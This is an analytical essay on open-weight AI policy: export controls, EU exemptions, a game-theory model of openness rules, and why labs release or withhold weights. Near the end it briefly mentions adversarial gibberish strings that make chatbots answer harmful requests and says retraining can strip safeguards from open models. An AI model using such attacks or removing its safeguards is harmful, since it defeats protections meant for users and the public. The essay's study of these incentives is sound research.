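The first American export control on AI models applied to closed models. On 12 June 2026, according to a Lawfare article, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have planned the release earlier, but the order gave it a selling point. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the policy expert Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open weights "at least on the margin". The ban had ended by early August, but foreign customers had seen how quickly they could lose access to hosted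 models.

In July, when officials suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, industry responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. The letter never mentions China. It argues that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and protect customers from dependence on one provider. It acknowledges "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared training data and evaluation tools, and opposes "premature restrictions".

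The letter had 25 signatories at first and later about 270. Most of them had an obvious interest in its success:

- Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run open models.
- Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing.
- Perplexity, Replit and other application makers benefit from cheaper models.
- Meta, Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI had all published weights already, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) points out.

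OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, because a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. But OpenAI also publishes some weights, and a rule against Chinese models might later have been extended to American ones. Signing was also easy, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to release anything.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply that opposes a ban but argues for other restrictions. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argues that banning American businesses from using open models would miss the people likely to misuse them. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, perhaps in secret, in which case it hardly matters whether anyone publishes the weights. His second worry is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological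 attacks. Open-weight models may be riskier in this respect, because it is "very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage".

Amodei therefore wants stricter chip controls, action against companies that train their models on closed models' outputs at industrial scale, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The third would bind Anthropic too, though developers that already test their models would find it easier to comply than new developers would.

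The main disagreement between the letter and the reply is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it does, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. The letter's evidence comes from software, where defenders can fix a flaw and distribute the fix within days. Both sides could be right about their own example, and a frontier model has abilities in both biology and software.

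Others object that Chinese models create dependence. A second Lawfare article compares free weights to the subsidized equipment that Chinese companies used to enter telecoms markets in poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain bargaining power over its network. The comparison fits cloud services better than weights, because a country can move weights to another company's servers.

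### Do American rules cover open weights?

An executive order of early June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. On 4 August, 11 days after the letter, officials explained the framework to the leading companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. This is consistent with a Bloomberg report, cited by the Chinese news site Guancha, that Chinese open models are exempt as well. Chinese laboratories were unlikely to volunteer their unreleased models to the American government in any case.

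*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said they might later include open models in the White House's AI framework. It is hard to check whether they have, because the White House kept the framework secret. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking for it to be published (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

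The exemption is misplaced, because a company that has built a model with dangerous hacking abilities can skip the government's review by publishing the weights, after which nobody can correct a mistake. Few companies would give away a valuable product to avoid a voluntary test, so the exemption probably causes few releases. It matters more for a company like Nvidia, which would publish anyway and now has less reason to let the government review its models first.

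Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its recommendations: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The article mentions no separate provision for open weights. The signatories include Nvidia and Meta, which publish open weights, but not Amazon, which released Ergo two months later. One recommended control, a system that blocks a model from launching cyberattacks, would work on a company's own servers but not on a downloaded copy.

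California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety report before deployment, which the law defines to include letting others copy and modify a model. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model.

### What the EU's exemption is worth

The EU's AI Act offers open models a legal advantage. Article 53 gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties:

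- prepare technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The act exempts open models from the first two requirements. It also excuses their developers, if based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data.

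A developer can lose the exemption because of its licence, its business model or the model's capability. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba released under Apache 2.0 could therefore qualify, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max could not. Kimi K3's licence, which requires large hosts to negotiate, would probably be disqualified too. Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model or for services tied to it.

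The last limit matters most for frontier models. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model has all four duties, whether or not the model is open, and must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, below the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds it, at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

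The EU thus rewards openness only in models some way behind the frontier, and the reward is small. Developers of open models usually write much of the required documentation anyway because their users need it, so the exemption mainly saves them legal work and some risk of a fine. European policymakers also have a reason not to make the exemption more generous, since it is available to Chinese developers as well as American ones. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models would replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones.

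### When a stricter definition of "open" backfires

A regulator that offers an exemption for open models has to define "open". *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice of definition as a game between a generalist, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces an openness threshold, θ, and a penalty, *p*, for falling short of it. The penalty can be the cost of duties that open models are exempt from.

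The generalist and specialist first negotiate how to split revenue. The generalist then chooses openness, ω, between nearly 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). Finally, the specialist improves the model from its starting performance, α₀, to α₁. Revenue equals α₁, and the payoffs are:

generalist = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − *c*(1 − ω)α₁ − *p* if ω is below θ

specialist = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − *c*ωα₁

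Here δ is the generalist's negotiated share, ε is the reputation it earns from openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model. Openness costs the generalist part of its revenue and some work on documentation and risk management, but moves running costs to the specialist. It also makes adaptation cheaper, so the specialist does more of it:

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − *c*ω]/2

Without regulation, the generalist tends to keep a good model closed because it can sell access without the specialist's improvements. With regulation, it compares the cost of meeting the threshold with the penalty. The table applies the formulas to a good model (α₀ = 1), with ε = 0.15, *c* = 0.01 and, for simplicity, an equal revenue split (δ = 0.5).

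| Threshold, θ | Penalty, *p* | Generalist's payoff if closed | Payoff if it meets the threshold | Generalist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.13 | meets the threshold |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.00 | stays closed and pays |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.11 | −0.12 | withdraws the model |

Raising the openness threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 makes the model less open. A model at 0.3 would no longer be exempt from the penalty, so the generalist releases the same closed model it would have chosen without the rule and pays the penalty. Raising the penalty as well can lead the generalist to comply, but if both are too high, it leaves the market.

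When the model is good, even a successful rule mostly shifts payoff from the generalist to the specialist. In the first row, the specialist's payoff rises from 0.50 without regulation to 0.68, while the generalist's falls from 0.49 to 0.13. With a weak model, both can gain. In Qiu and colleagues' example with α₀ = 0.1, the unregulated payoffs are 0.047 for the generalist and 0.049 for the specialist. By their formulas, a threshold of 0.4 and nearly all the negotiated revenue for the generalist would raise these to about 0.074 and 0.055. The penalty makes this outcome possible by making the generalist's promise to open the model believable. Without it, the generalist would do better by keeping the model closed once it had secured such a large share.

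Qiu and colleagues conclude that rules should change as models improve, and that regulators should not put effort into thresholds that developers will ignore. Their conclusions are relevant to proposals to tighten the EU's definition of open source. If the EU adopted the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, Mistral Large 3 would lose any exemption it now has, because that standard also covers training data.

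Mistral would probably not close its models in response, though. In the game, a developer closes its model if it opened it only to avoid the penalty, whereas Mistral has commercial reasons to publish weights and could write the extra documentation. The game also leaves out competitors and the harm that an open model might do. It applies little to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations in the EU, because open and closed models have the same duties above that threshold and openness avoids no penalty.

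### National models in smaller states

Governments elsewhere fund models directly and usually choose to release the weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* summarizes an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that covers government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. As of January 2026, the index listed 50 language model projects, of which 37 had published weights (11 with restrictions) and six more had promised to. Only three were clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA, a model for Oman's government and a Vietnamese administrative pilot.

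Many governments fund developers that they control or that already favour openness, so they do not always need to make it a condition of funding. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Switzerland's Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They had presented full openness as the project's purpose, and published the weights, training data and code in September 2025. BharatGen, an Indian university consortium with government funding, also publishes its weights.

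In the United Arab Emirates, the state-backed university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released K2-Think as an open model. The government's Technology Innovation Institute cared little about direct revenue from an earlier model, Falcon. In 2023 it asked commercial users for royalties, but dropped them within days and adopted the Apache 2.0 license.

South Korea's government has to work with companies that have their own plans for their models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for chips, data and other support. The teams proposed to publish models that other companies could use commercially, and all five had released weights by early 2026. The ministry wanted the models to be open, but it was strictest about requiring them to be Korean-made. In January 2026 it eliminated the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because one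 component of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

A government that wants its own copy of a model for the sake of sovereignty could keep that copy private, as Oman does. Publishing the model lets local companies and universities build on it, and brings prestige by showing foreigners what the country can do. Few national models have a lead that customers would pay for, and in Habibi's analysis a developer without such a lead gives up little by publishing. Many projects also start from someone else's open model and generally keep its licence. The high rate of openness is therefore weak evidence that governments would publish a national model that could compete with the best closed ones.

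### Dependence on other countries' releases

Of the 40 projects that disclosed how they built their models, 23 started at least partly from an existing open model. Some used several, and CNAS counted 36 uses in all. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Qwen for five. K2-Think, a flagship Emirati model, is built on Qwen 2.5.

China's draft export rules drew attention to this dependence. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) treats them as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) treats them as a reminder that Beijing can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. The automatic licence supports the Straits Times' reading.

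Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark was a larger change for the projects in the index than anything in the Chinese draft, because they used Llama nearly three times as often as Qwen. The balance is shifting toward Qwen, which gained one new national project in every quarter of 2025. The governments of Singapore and Rio de Janeiro have since built models on it. But Alibaba is also keeping more of its best models closed, so countries that move from Llama to Qwen may again find the best models withheld.

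A national model would keep working after a cut-off but fall behind as newer models appeared, and the government would have to find another supplier or train its own. Switzerland, Spain and several other European states have begun to train models from scratch. Training Switzerland's Apertus took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations by the usual estimate, about a sixth of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model a year earlier. Such a model can protect a country from losing access altogether, but a government that wants frontier performance still depends on what American and Chinese companies decide to publish.

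## Working out which incentive decided a particular release

A release can please a company's shareholders, researchers and government at once, so a list of who gained does not show whose gain decided the release. Looking at moments when a company changed its policy is more useful, because an incentive that was equally strong before and after the change cannot by itself explain the change.

### What each explanation predicts

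A company that decides on commercial grounds should close its models as it nears the frontier or earns more from hosted access, and open them once a free rival has caught up and few customers would pay. In between, it might publish only its smaller models, or publish its best one under a licence that protects its fees. Giving away a clear lead that it could have sold would count against a commercial explanation.

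If researchers' career incentives decide whether a company releases its weights, we should expect technical staff to resist a move to closed weights, which give outsiders less of their work to judge, and some to leave over it. We should also expect their resistance to change what the company does. If staff resign and the company closes its weights anyway, the resignations show that staff cared about openness, but not that they controlled the decision.

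If the state decides, releases should follow changes in policy whatever happens to revenue. Companies under the same government should also tend to change their release practices at about the same time.

| Company and date | Weights published or withheld | Licence | Stated reason | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, from 2025 | Published flagship GLM models after a closed flagship in 2024 | MIT, a permissive software licence (GLM-5.2) | Fame, then paid use; Americans avoid Chinese hosted access | Commerce |
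| Alibaba, January 2025 to July 2026 | Withheld the largest Qwen models, published smaller ones | None for the largest | No public reason found; management reaffirmed its open-source strategy | Commerce |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | Published a text-only Qwen3.8-Max | Custom, with limits on large hosts | No public reason found | Commerce, perhaps with the state |
| ByteDance, to August 2026 | Withheld Doubao | None | No public reason found | Commerce |
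| Moonshot, July 2026 | Published Kimi K3 | Custom, with limits on large hosts | Customers (2025); contributing to global innovation (later) | Commerce, with difficulty |
| Meta, 2026 | Withheld Muse Spark, promised the smaller Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 for Glimmer | Spark "not suitable for open sourcing" | Commerce, with difficulty |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Published two gpt-oss models, withheld GPT-5 | Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss | Spreading American models built on democratic values | Commerce for what it withheld |

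### Zhipu, OpenAI and ByteDance

Zhipu's change of policy is the easiest to explain because Zixuan Li, who directs its product strategy, described it in an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*. Li said that DeepSeek's R1 showed Zhipu in early 2025 that a company could become famous for an open model and still sell access to it. American customers would not use a Chinese company's hosted service, but they might run the weights themselves or go through an American host, so Zhipu gave up little American revenue by publishing them.

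The timing fits this account better than the alternatives. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in the summer of 2025, before the State Council endorsed open source that August. Many of the people who trained it were PhD students, who Li said treat GLM as their biggest achievement. They had a career reason to want attention, but there is no sign that this reason was weaker in 2024, when the flagship was closed. AI Proem quotes Li as saying the group was already famous for its open models when it still used the name of its Tsinghua University laboratory, but that habit of openness had not kept the flagship open in 2024.

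OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the gpt-oss project in March 2025, months before the Trump administration's AI Action Plan praised open models. The release of gpt-oss less than two weeks after the plan is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to policy. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model, as one would expect from a company that depends on selling hosted access. OpenAI's gain from gpt-oss is less clear. It could have been goodwill in Washington, help with recruitment or a way to compete with DeepSeek, and the release alone doesn't show which.

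ByteDance is a useful comparison with Zhipu because it has the same government but kept its models closed. Cheung and Wang reported in August 2026 that its Doubao models were still closed, a month after Xi Jinping called in Shanghai for openness. ByteDance had more to lose than Zhipu by publishing. Cheng reported in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that Doubao was approaching 200 million daily users in March. ByteDance also has less need of openness to attract staff. Li said that large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba get first pick of recruits because they pay more.

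### Alibaba closes, then reopens

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts that Alibaba's Max line, its largest Qwen models, began in January 2025 with hosted access only. The company went further around the start of April 2026, when it launched three closed models within three days, including the mid-range Qwen3.6-Plus, according to Jordamøn (2026). Qwen3.7-Max followed in May, also closed. In August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model anyone could download.

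People inside Alibaba had been discussing the commercial case for closing its models for some time. Executives worried that open models were taking sales from hosted access, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* (2026). Cheung and Wang cite a Chinese press report from January 2026 that the technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers put more emphasis on access fees.

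Several of Qwen's technical leaders then left. Hui Binyuan, who led its coding models, left in January. Lin Junyang, who ran the whole technical effort, resigned in early March. So did Yu Bowen, who led post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant). At first sight, this is what the career explanation predicts.

But most of the reporting gives other reasons for the departures. Cheng describes an emergency meeting on 4 March at which staff questioned Alibaba's leaders about splitting up the team, a new recruit from Google DeepMind, the model roadmap, and shortages of computing and staff. Caixin Global (2026) adds that Lin wanted to keep the stages of training together and give the team more control of its infrastructure. Openness may have come up in the discussion of the roadmap, though Cheng does not mention it. Hui's move to Meta, which launched the closed Muse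 Spark a few months later, also suggests that Hui did not leave over open weights.

The dispute did not divide engineers neatly from managers, either. Former staff told Cheng's colleagues that Lin and an earlier technical head had pushed Alibaba towards open source in 2023, but Caixin Global's sources say Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer, defined the strategy. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reports that Zhou took temporary charge of the whole laboratory in March. Cheung and Wang's suggestion that the disagreement may have led him to leave therefore seems mistaken, at least for the period they describe.

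The staff departures did not stop the closures. On 5 March, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told employees that the company would keep to its open-source strategy. About four weeks later, it launched the three closed models. Wu could say that the company had kept its promise because smaller models stayed open, but any engineers who had wanted full release did not get it.

The reopening is harder to explain. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, and said that open weights would follow. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson suspects that the speech changed the company's mind. This is reasonable, because the speech was Xi's most detailed discussion of AI so far, according to Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), and Alibaba's leaders would have paid attention to it.

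They would also have considered Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced, with a promise of open weights, three days before Alibaba's preview. On Artificial Analysis's general index, K3 scored 60 in August and Qwen3.8-Max scored 58. Once customers could download a slightly better model, Alibaba had little lead left to charge for. In Habibi's model, a company should release its weights at that point.

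The release terms also suggest that Alibaba was protecting its income. The downloadable version cannot handle images or video, and it lacks the hosted version's million-token context window. A company that earns more than $50 million a year from hosting the model, or from a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate agreement. The small 27-billion-parameter version has no such limits. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* interprets the two licences as a sales strategy in which developers start with the free model and eventually have to pay Alibaba if their businesses grow.

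Political pressure might explain why Alibaba published anything, but not why it chose these limits. Official praise had not been enough before, since Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, a month after the State Council's endorsement. K3 is therefore the likelier cause, though the speech may have settled a close decision.

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen3.7-Max closed fits the commercial account badly. The model scores 47 on the same index, and GLM-5.2, which scores 53, had been free to download since June. Perhaps Alibaba saw no point in publishing a model it was about to replace.

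### Moonshot and Meta

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, made the commercial prediction himself in March 2024, when Kimi was closed. He told an interviewer that if he had a leading model, open-sourcing it "would very likely be irrational", and that laggards were the ones who might do it (quoted in Kotasthane et al.). Moonshot's first change of policy fit that prediction. It began releasing its own models after it lost momentum when DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, according to The Wire China (2025).

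By the same rule, Moonshot should have kept a model as strong as K3 closed. Its licence and its shortage of chips may explain why it didn't. Moonshot was short of chips in July 2026. Three days after announcing the model, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. Kotasthane and colleagues object that Meta published Llama with plenty of chips, and that China's smaller start-ups often began with closed models despite being short of chips. Their examples show that a shortage is neither necessary for a release nor enough to cause one, but not that it was unimportant in this case.

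State incentives explain the release less well. Moonshot promised the weights the day before Xi spoke, and only weeks after officials had talked with other companies about limiting foreign downloads. Someone in government may have encouraged Moonshot privately, but public policy gave it reasons both to release the weights and to withhold them.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test. Willison reports that Moonshot launched hosted access on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. On what seems to be a harder version of the Artificial Analysis index, the model scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Moonshot also charged a third less than it had for K3. A company that still could not serve its customers would have little reason to cut its price, unless the new model was much cheaper to run.

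The essay *Open Weight Durability* predicts that a Chinese laboratory would stop publishing weights if its models beat models such as Claude or GPT. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's model on this index but lost to Anthropic's best, and Amazon was treating it as an open-weight model by December. The prediction has not quite failed, but Moonshot has come closer to the frontier with an open-weight model than one would expect from a simple commercial account.

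Meta presents the opposite problem, since it stopped releasing open weights without being clearly ahead. According to the same essay, Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. Meta may have seen its position that way in the spring of 2026. By August, though, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, below two Chinese open-weight models, and Meta still had not released the model's weights.

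Commercial incentives could still explain the decision if Meta was acting on the lead it hoped to have. It may also have wanted to avoid helping competitors. RedMonk attributes some of the growing reluctance of American companies to a fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Both explanations are plausible, but there is no evidence from inside Meta for either. Government policy does not explain much, since Meta closed its best model after the US government had endorsed open ones.

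Meta announced in August that it would release Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, under Apache 2.0. Before the weights appeared, it announced a newer version, also due "soon", and RedMonk was still waiting for the weights in early September. A promise to release weights is weak evidence about a company's incentives, because the company gets favourable attention straight away and can put off the release.

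### How these judgements go wrong

People give reasons for releasing a model that suit them. In the 2025 interview about finding customers, Yang said K2 was released partly out of belief and partly to compete. In the party newspaper People's Daily, Yang presented openness as a way for China to contribute to global innovation. Mark Zuckerberg argued in The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that wide distribution makes models safer, but Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* pointed out that his company's best model stayed closed.

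In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) admits to an interest of this kind, as an academic whose research depends on open models. Such an admission deserves more trust than a flattering explanation. Li first said that Zhipu's top priority was contributing to research, then described how openness brought fame and paying customers. The second reason is more believable because it is less flattering to Zhipu.

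A single event can also strengthen several incentives at once. Zhipu and Moonshot became more open after R1, and Stanford HAI notes that Baidu, another large Chinese company, also moved away from a closed strategy. This looks like a response to the market. But R1's success also showed the government how much influence an open model could win abroad, and it raised the standing of the researchers behind it. Kotasthane and colleagues call China's open-weight strategy "overdetermined", meaning it has more reasons behind it than it needs. If they are right, removing any one incentive might change nothing, and no single incentive would have decided the release.

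Studying only released models creates another error. Suppose researchers press for publication at ten laboratories, and only two of the laboratories publish. Someone who looks only at those two will find staff pressure behind every release, even though it failed eight times out of ten. The cases here include some closed models, but they still over-represent companies that changed their minds in public. A laboratory that has always kept its weights private, as Anthropic has, provides no reversal to study, and any arguments among its staff may never reach the press.

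The commercial explanation also has a weakness, because it fits too easily. It can explain a closed model by the company's desire for fees, and an open one by its desire for customers, its lack of chips, or its hope of hurting a competitor. Commerce is the best fit in every row of the table partly because it covers so many motives. The only safeguard is to state in advance what would count against it. For example, if Moonshot released a model that beat every closed one, had enough chips to serve it, and let large hosts use it without paying, no ordinary commercial motive would explain the decision.

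### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal revenue forecasts would be better evidence than interviews. CnTechPost reports that Alibaba was trying to work out how open releases affect its sales of hosted access. If that analysis showed a loss and Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max anyway, the case that political pressure decided the release would be much stronger. Zhipu may be easier to study from outside, because its prospectus describes it mainly as a seller of model access and investors will expect regular accounts. Its hosted revenue before and after each release would show how much business it gives up.

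Employment contracts that promise publication and records of where departing staff go can help show whether career incentives affected a release. If engineers who resign after a company closes its models mostly join laboratories with open models, and accept lower pay, openness probably mattered to them. To show that these engineers influenced the company, a researcher would also need an example of managers reopening models to keep them. Alibaba resumed open releases more than four months after Lin resigned, and none of the reports connects the two events.

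State influence is the hardest to observe, because officials can give instructions by telephone. The best alternative to direct evidence is to compare companies that face the same policy but have different amounts to lose by releasing their models' weights. If ByteDance had opened Doubao within weeks of Xi's speech, despite its enormous hosted business, that would have been strong evidence of state influence.

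Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.4 has several possible explanations. The company published the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after giving subscribers access. When it launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026, it said it would release the weights only after "necessary safety hardening", and Willison could use the model only by buying a subscription. The safety reason is credible because Anthropic had found in September that GLM-5.3 could fully hijack a program in 4% of trials, close to the 6% for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos Preview. But a delay also sells subscriptions, and China's new export registration could cause a delay too.

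How the delay ends should help show whether safety, revenue or the government caused it. If safety was the reason, Zhipu should be able to show what it changed and how the published weights perform on the same tests. If Zhipu releases the weights unchanged just as a stronger paid model replaces GLM-5.4, that would suggest revenue was the reason. If other Chinese laboratories hold back comparable models at the same time and release them once they have registered, the government is the more likely cause.

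## How much evaluation and red-teaming are rewarded now

Zhipu's promise to do safety work before releasing GLM-5.4's weights is unusual among open-weight developers. Companies, researchers and governments can all gain from publishing a strong model, but it is less obvious who gains from testing it first.

### Which safety work gets noticed

Lerner and Tirole expected programmers to be keen on work that other programmers would notice, such as operating systems and programming languages. They expected weaker incentives for documentation, technical support, simple interfaces and compatibility with older versions, because this work mainly helps less expert users. Supporters of the programming language Perl tried to set up an institute to get the less glamorous work done. The attempt failed, though Lerner and Tirole thought personalities may have been the reason.

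Routine safety testing has the same problem. Running the same harmful requests on every new version of a model is useful, but it takes little visible ingenuity. The best result is also the dullest, since the tester has no failures to report when the model is safe. Outsiders can't easily tell a careful test that found nothing from a careless one that missed something, so a clean result is weak evidence of the tester's talent.

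Red-teaming is better rewarded when it produces a striking new attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) found strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Anyone could see that the attack worked and that finding it took skill, and the paper has well over a thousand citations.

A popular benchmark also brings lasting recognition, because developers keep using it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 hacking tasks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhipu published a CyberGym score for GLM-5.3, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

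Developing defences is riskier for a researcher's reputation than developing attacks, because an attack has to work only once and a rival may break a new defence within months. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe work on protecting open models as potentially "high-risk" and of "limited reward", because enough retraining can undo any safeguard. They know of no training method meant to resist this that has survived more than several hundred steps of retraining in attacks by other teams.

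If researchers respond to these rewards, they will probably produce plenty of new attacks and benchmarks but too few repeated tests, careful negative results and fixes.

### How a reward for one task takes time from another

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how paying for one kind of work can reduce another. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

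In the simplest version, the worker cares only about the total amount of effort, not how it is divided:

worker's payoff = *a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the hours spent on each task, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rewards per hour, and *C* is the burden of the total effort. The worker will do both tasks only if the two rewards are equal. Otherwise, the worker always gains by moving an hour to the task with the higher reward.

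If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, *a*₂ is zero and any bonus for the first task draws effort away from the second. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because they enjoy it or feel they should. An employer who values both tasks may therefore do best to pay a fixed salary and no bonuses.

Suppose a researcher has ten hours to divide between capability work and evaluation, and wants to maximize career benefit. An hour of capability work earns 10 points of career benefit and an hour of evaluation earns 6, so the researcher spends all ten hours on capability work. If a funder raises the reward for evaluation to 9 points an hour, the researcher still does no evaluation, because each hour moved would lose a point. At 11 points, the researcher spends all ten hours on evaluation. A funder that stopped at 9 might wrongly conclude that researchers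 do not respond to incentives.

Real changes are more gradual, partly because the first hours on a task are often the most valuable. Suppose that each hour already spent on a task lowers the reward for the next by half a point. The researcher then divides the time so that another hour would earn the same on either task:

| Initial reward for an hour of evaluation | Hours on evaluation if rewards stay constant | Hours on evaluation if rewards fall |
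|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 | 10 | 6 |

Researchers also differ in skill and taste. One might switch to evaluation at a reward of 7 and another might refuse at 12, so the field would shift gradually even if each person switched in a single step.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to some workers and harder-to-measure tasks to others. A laboratory with a separate safety team does roughly this. Its testers then have no reason to neglect testing for capability work, but executives still decide how many testers to hire and how long to let them delay a launch. Customers can compare capability scores on launch day, while thorough testing takes time and may produce bad news.

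### What open-weight developers publish

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded model from each of the ten most downloaded organizations that had released models in 2025. They looked for five kinds of safety work that matter especially for open weights. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, had published tests of what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to cause harm. None of the reports mentioned training the model to resist such retraining, releasing it in stages, or tracing copies afterwards.

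The missing retraining tests are a serious gap, although Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have done work it did not report. Their count also excludes ordinary safety tests, so it understates how much testing some developers did.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 75% had safety-related fields in their model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. But many cards gave only general warnings, such as "the model may produce harmful content", and didn't describe a test or a failure.

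The amount of safety information in a model card depended mainly on the developer. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so users do not seem to favor models with fuller documentation. This is weak evidence, though, because the sample contained only popular models and the download counts include automated downloads, which don't reflect what users want.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked a panel of experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are all known for open-weight models, each received an F. None of the four had published a safety framework, a document that sets out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

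Openness alone does not explain these grades. xAI received a D− for a closed model, and the Alibaba model in the index, Qwen 3.5 Max, came from a line that Alibaba kept closed at the time. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, and only Zhipu, among the four companies with an F, answered the institute's survey.

Reports on individual models show the same unevenness. The table combines findings from Casper and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute and Stanford HAI.

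| Open-weight model | What the developer reported about safety tests |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | A 12-page safety report, in a later peer-reviewed paper |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | A section on safety evaluations, two and a half weeks after launch |
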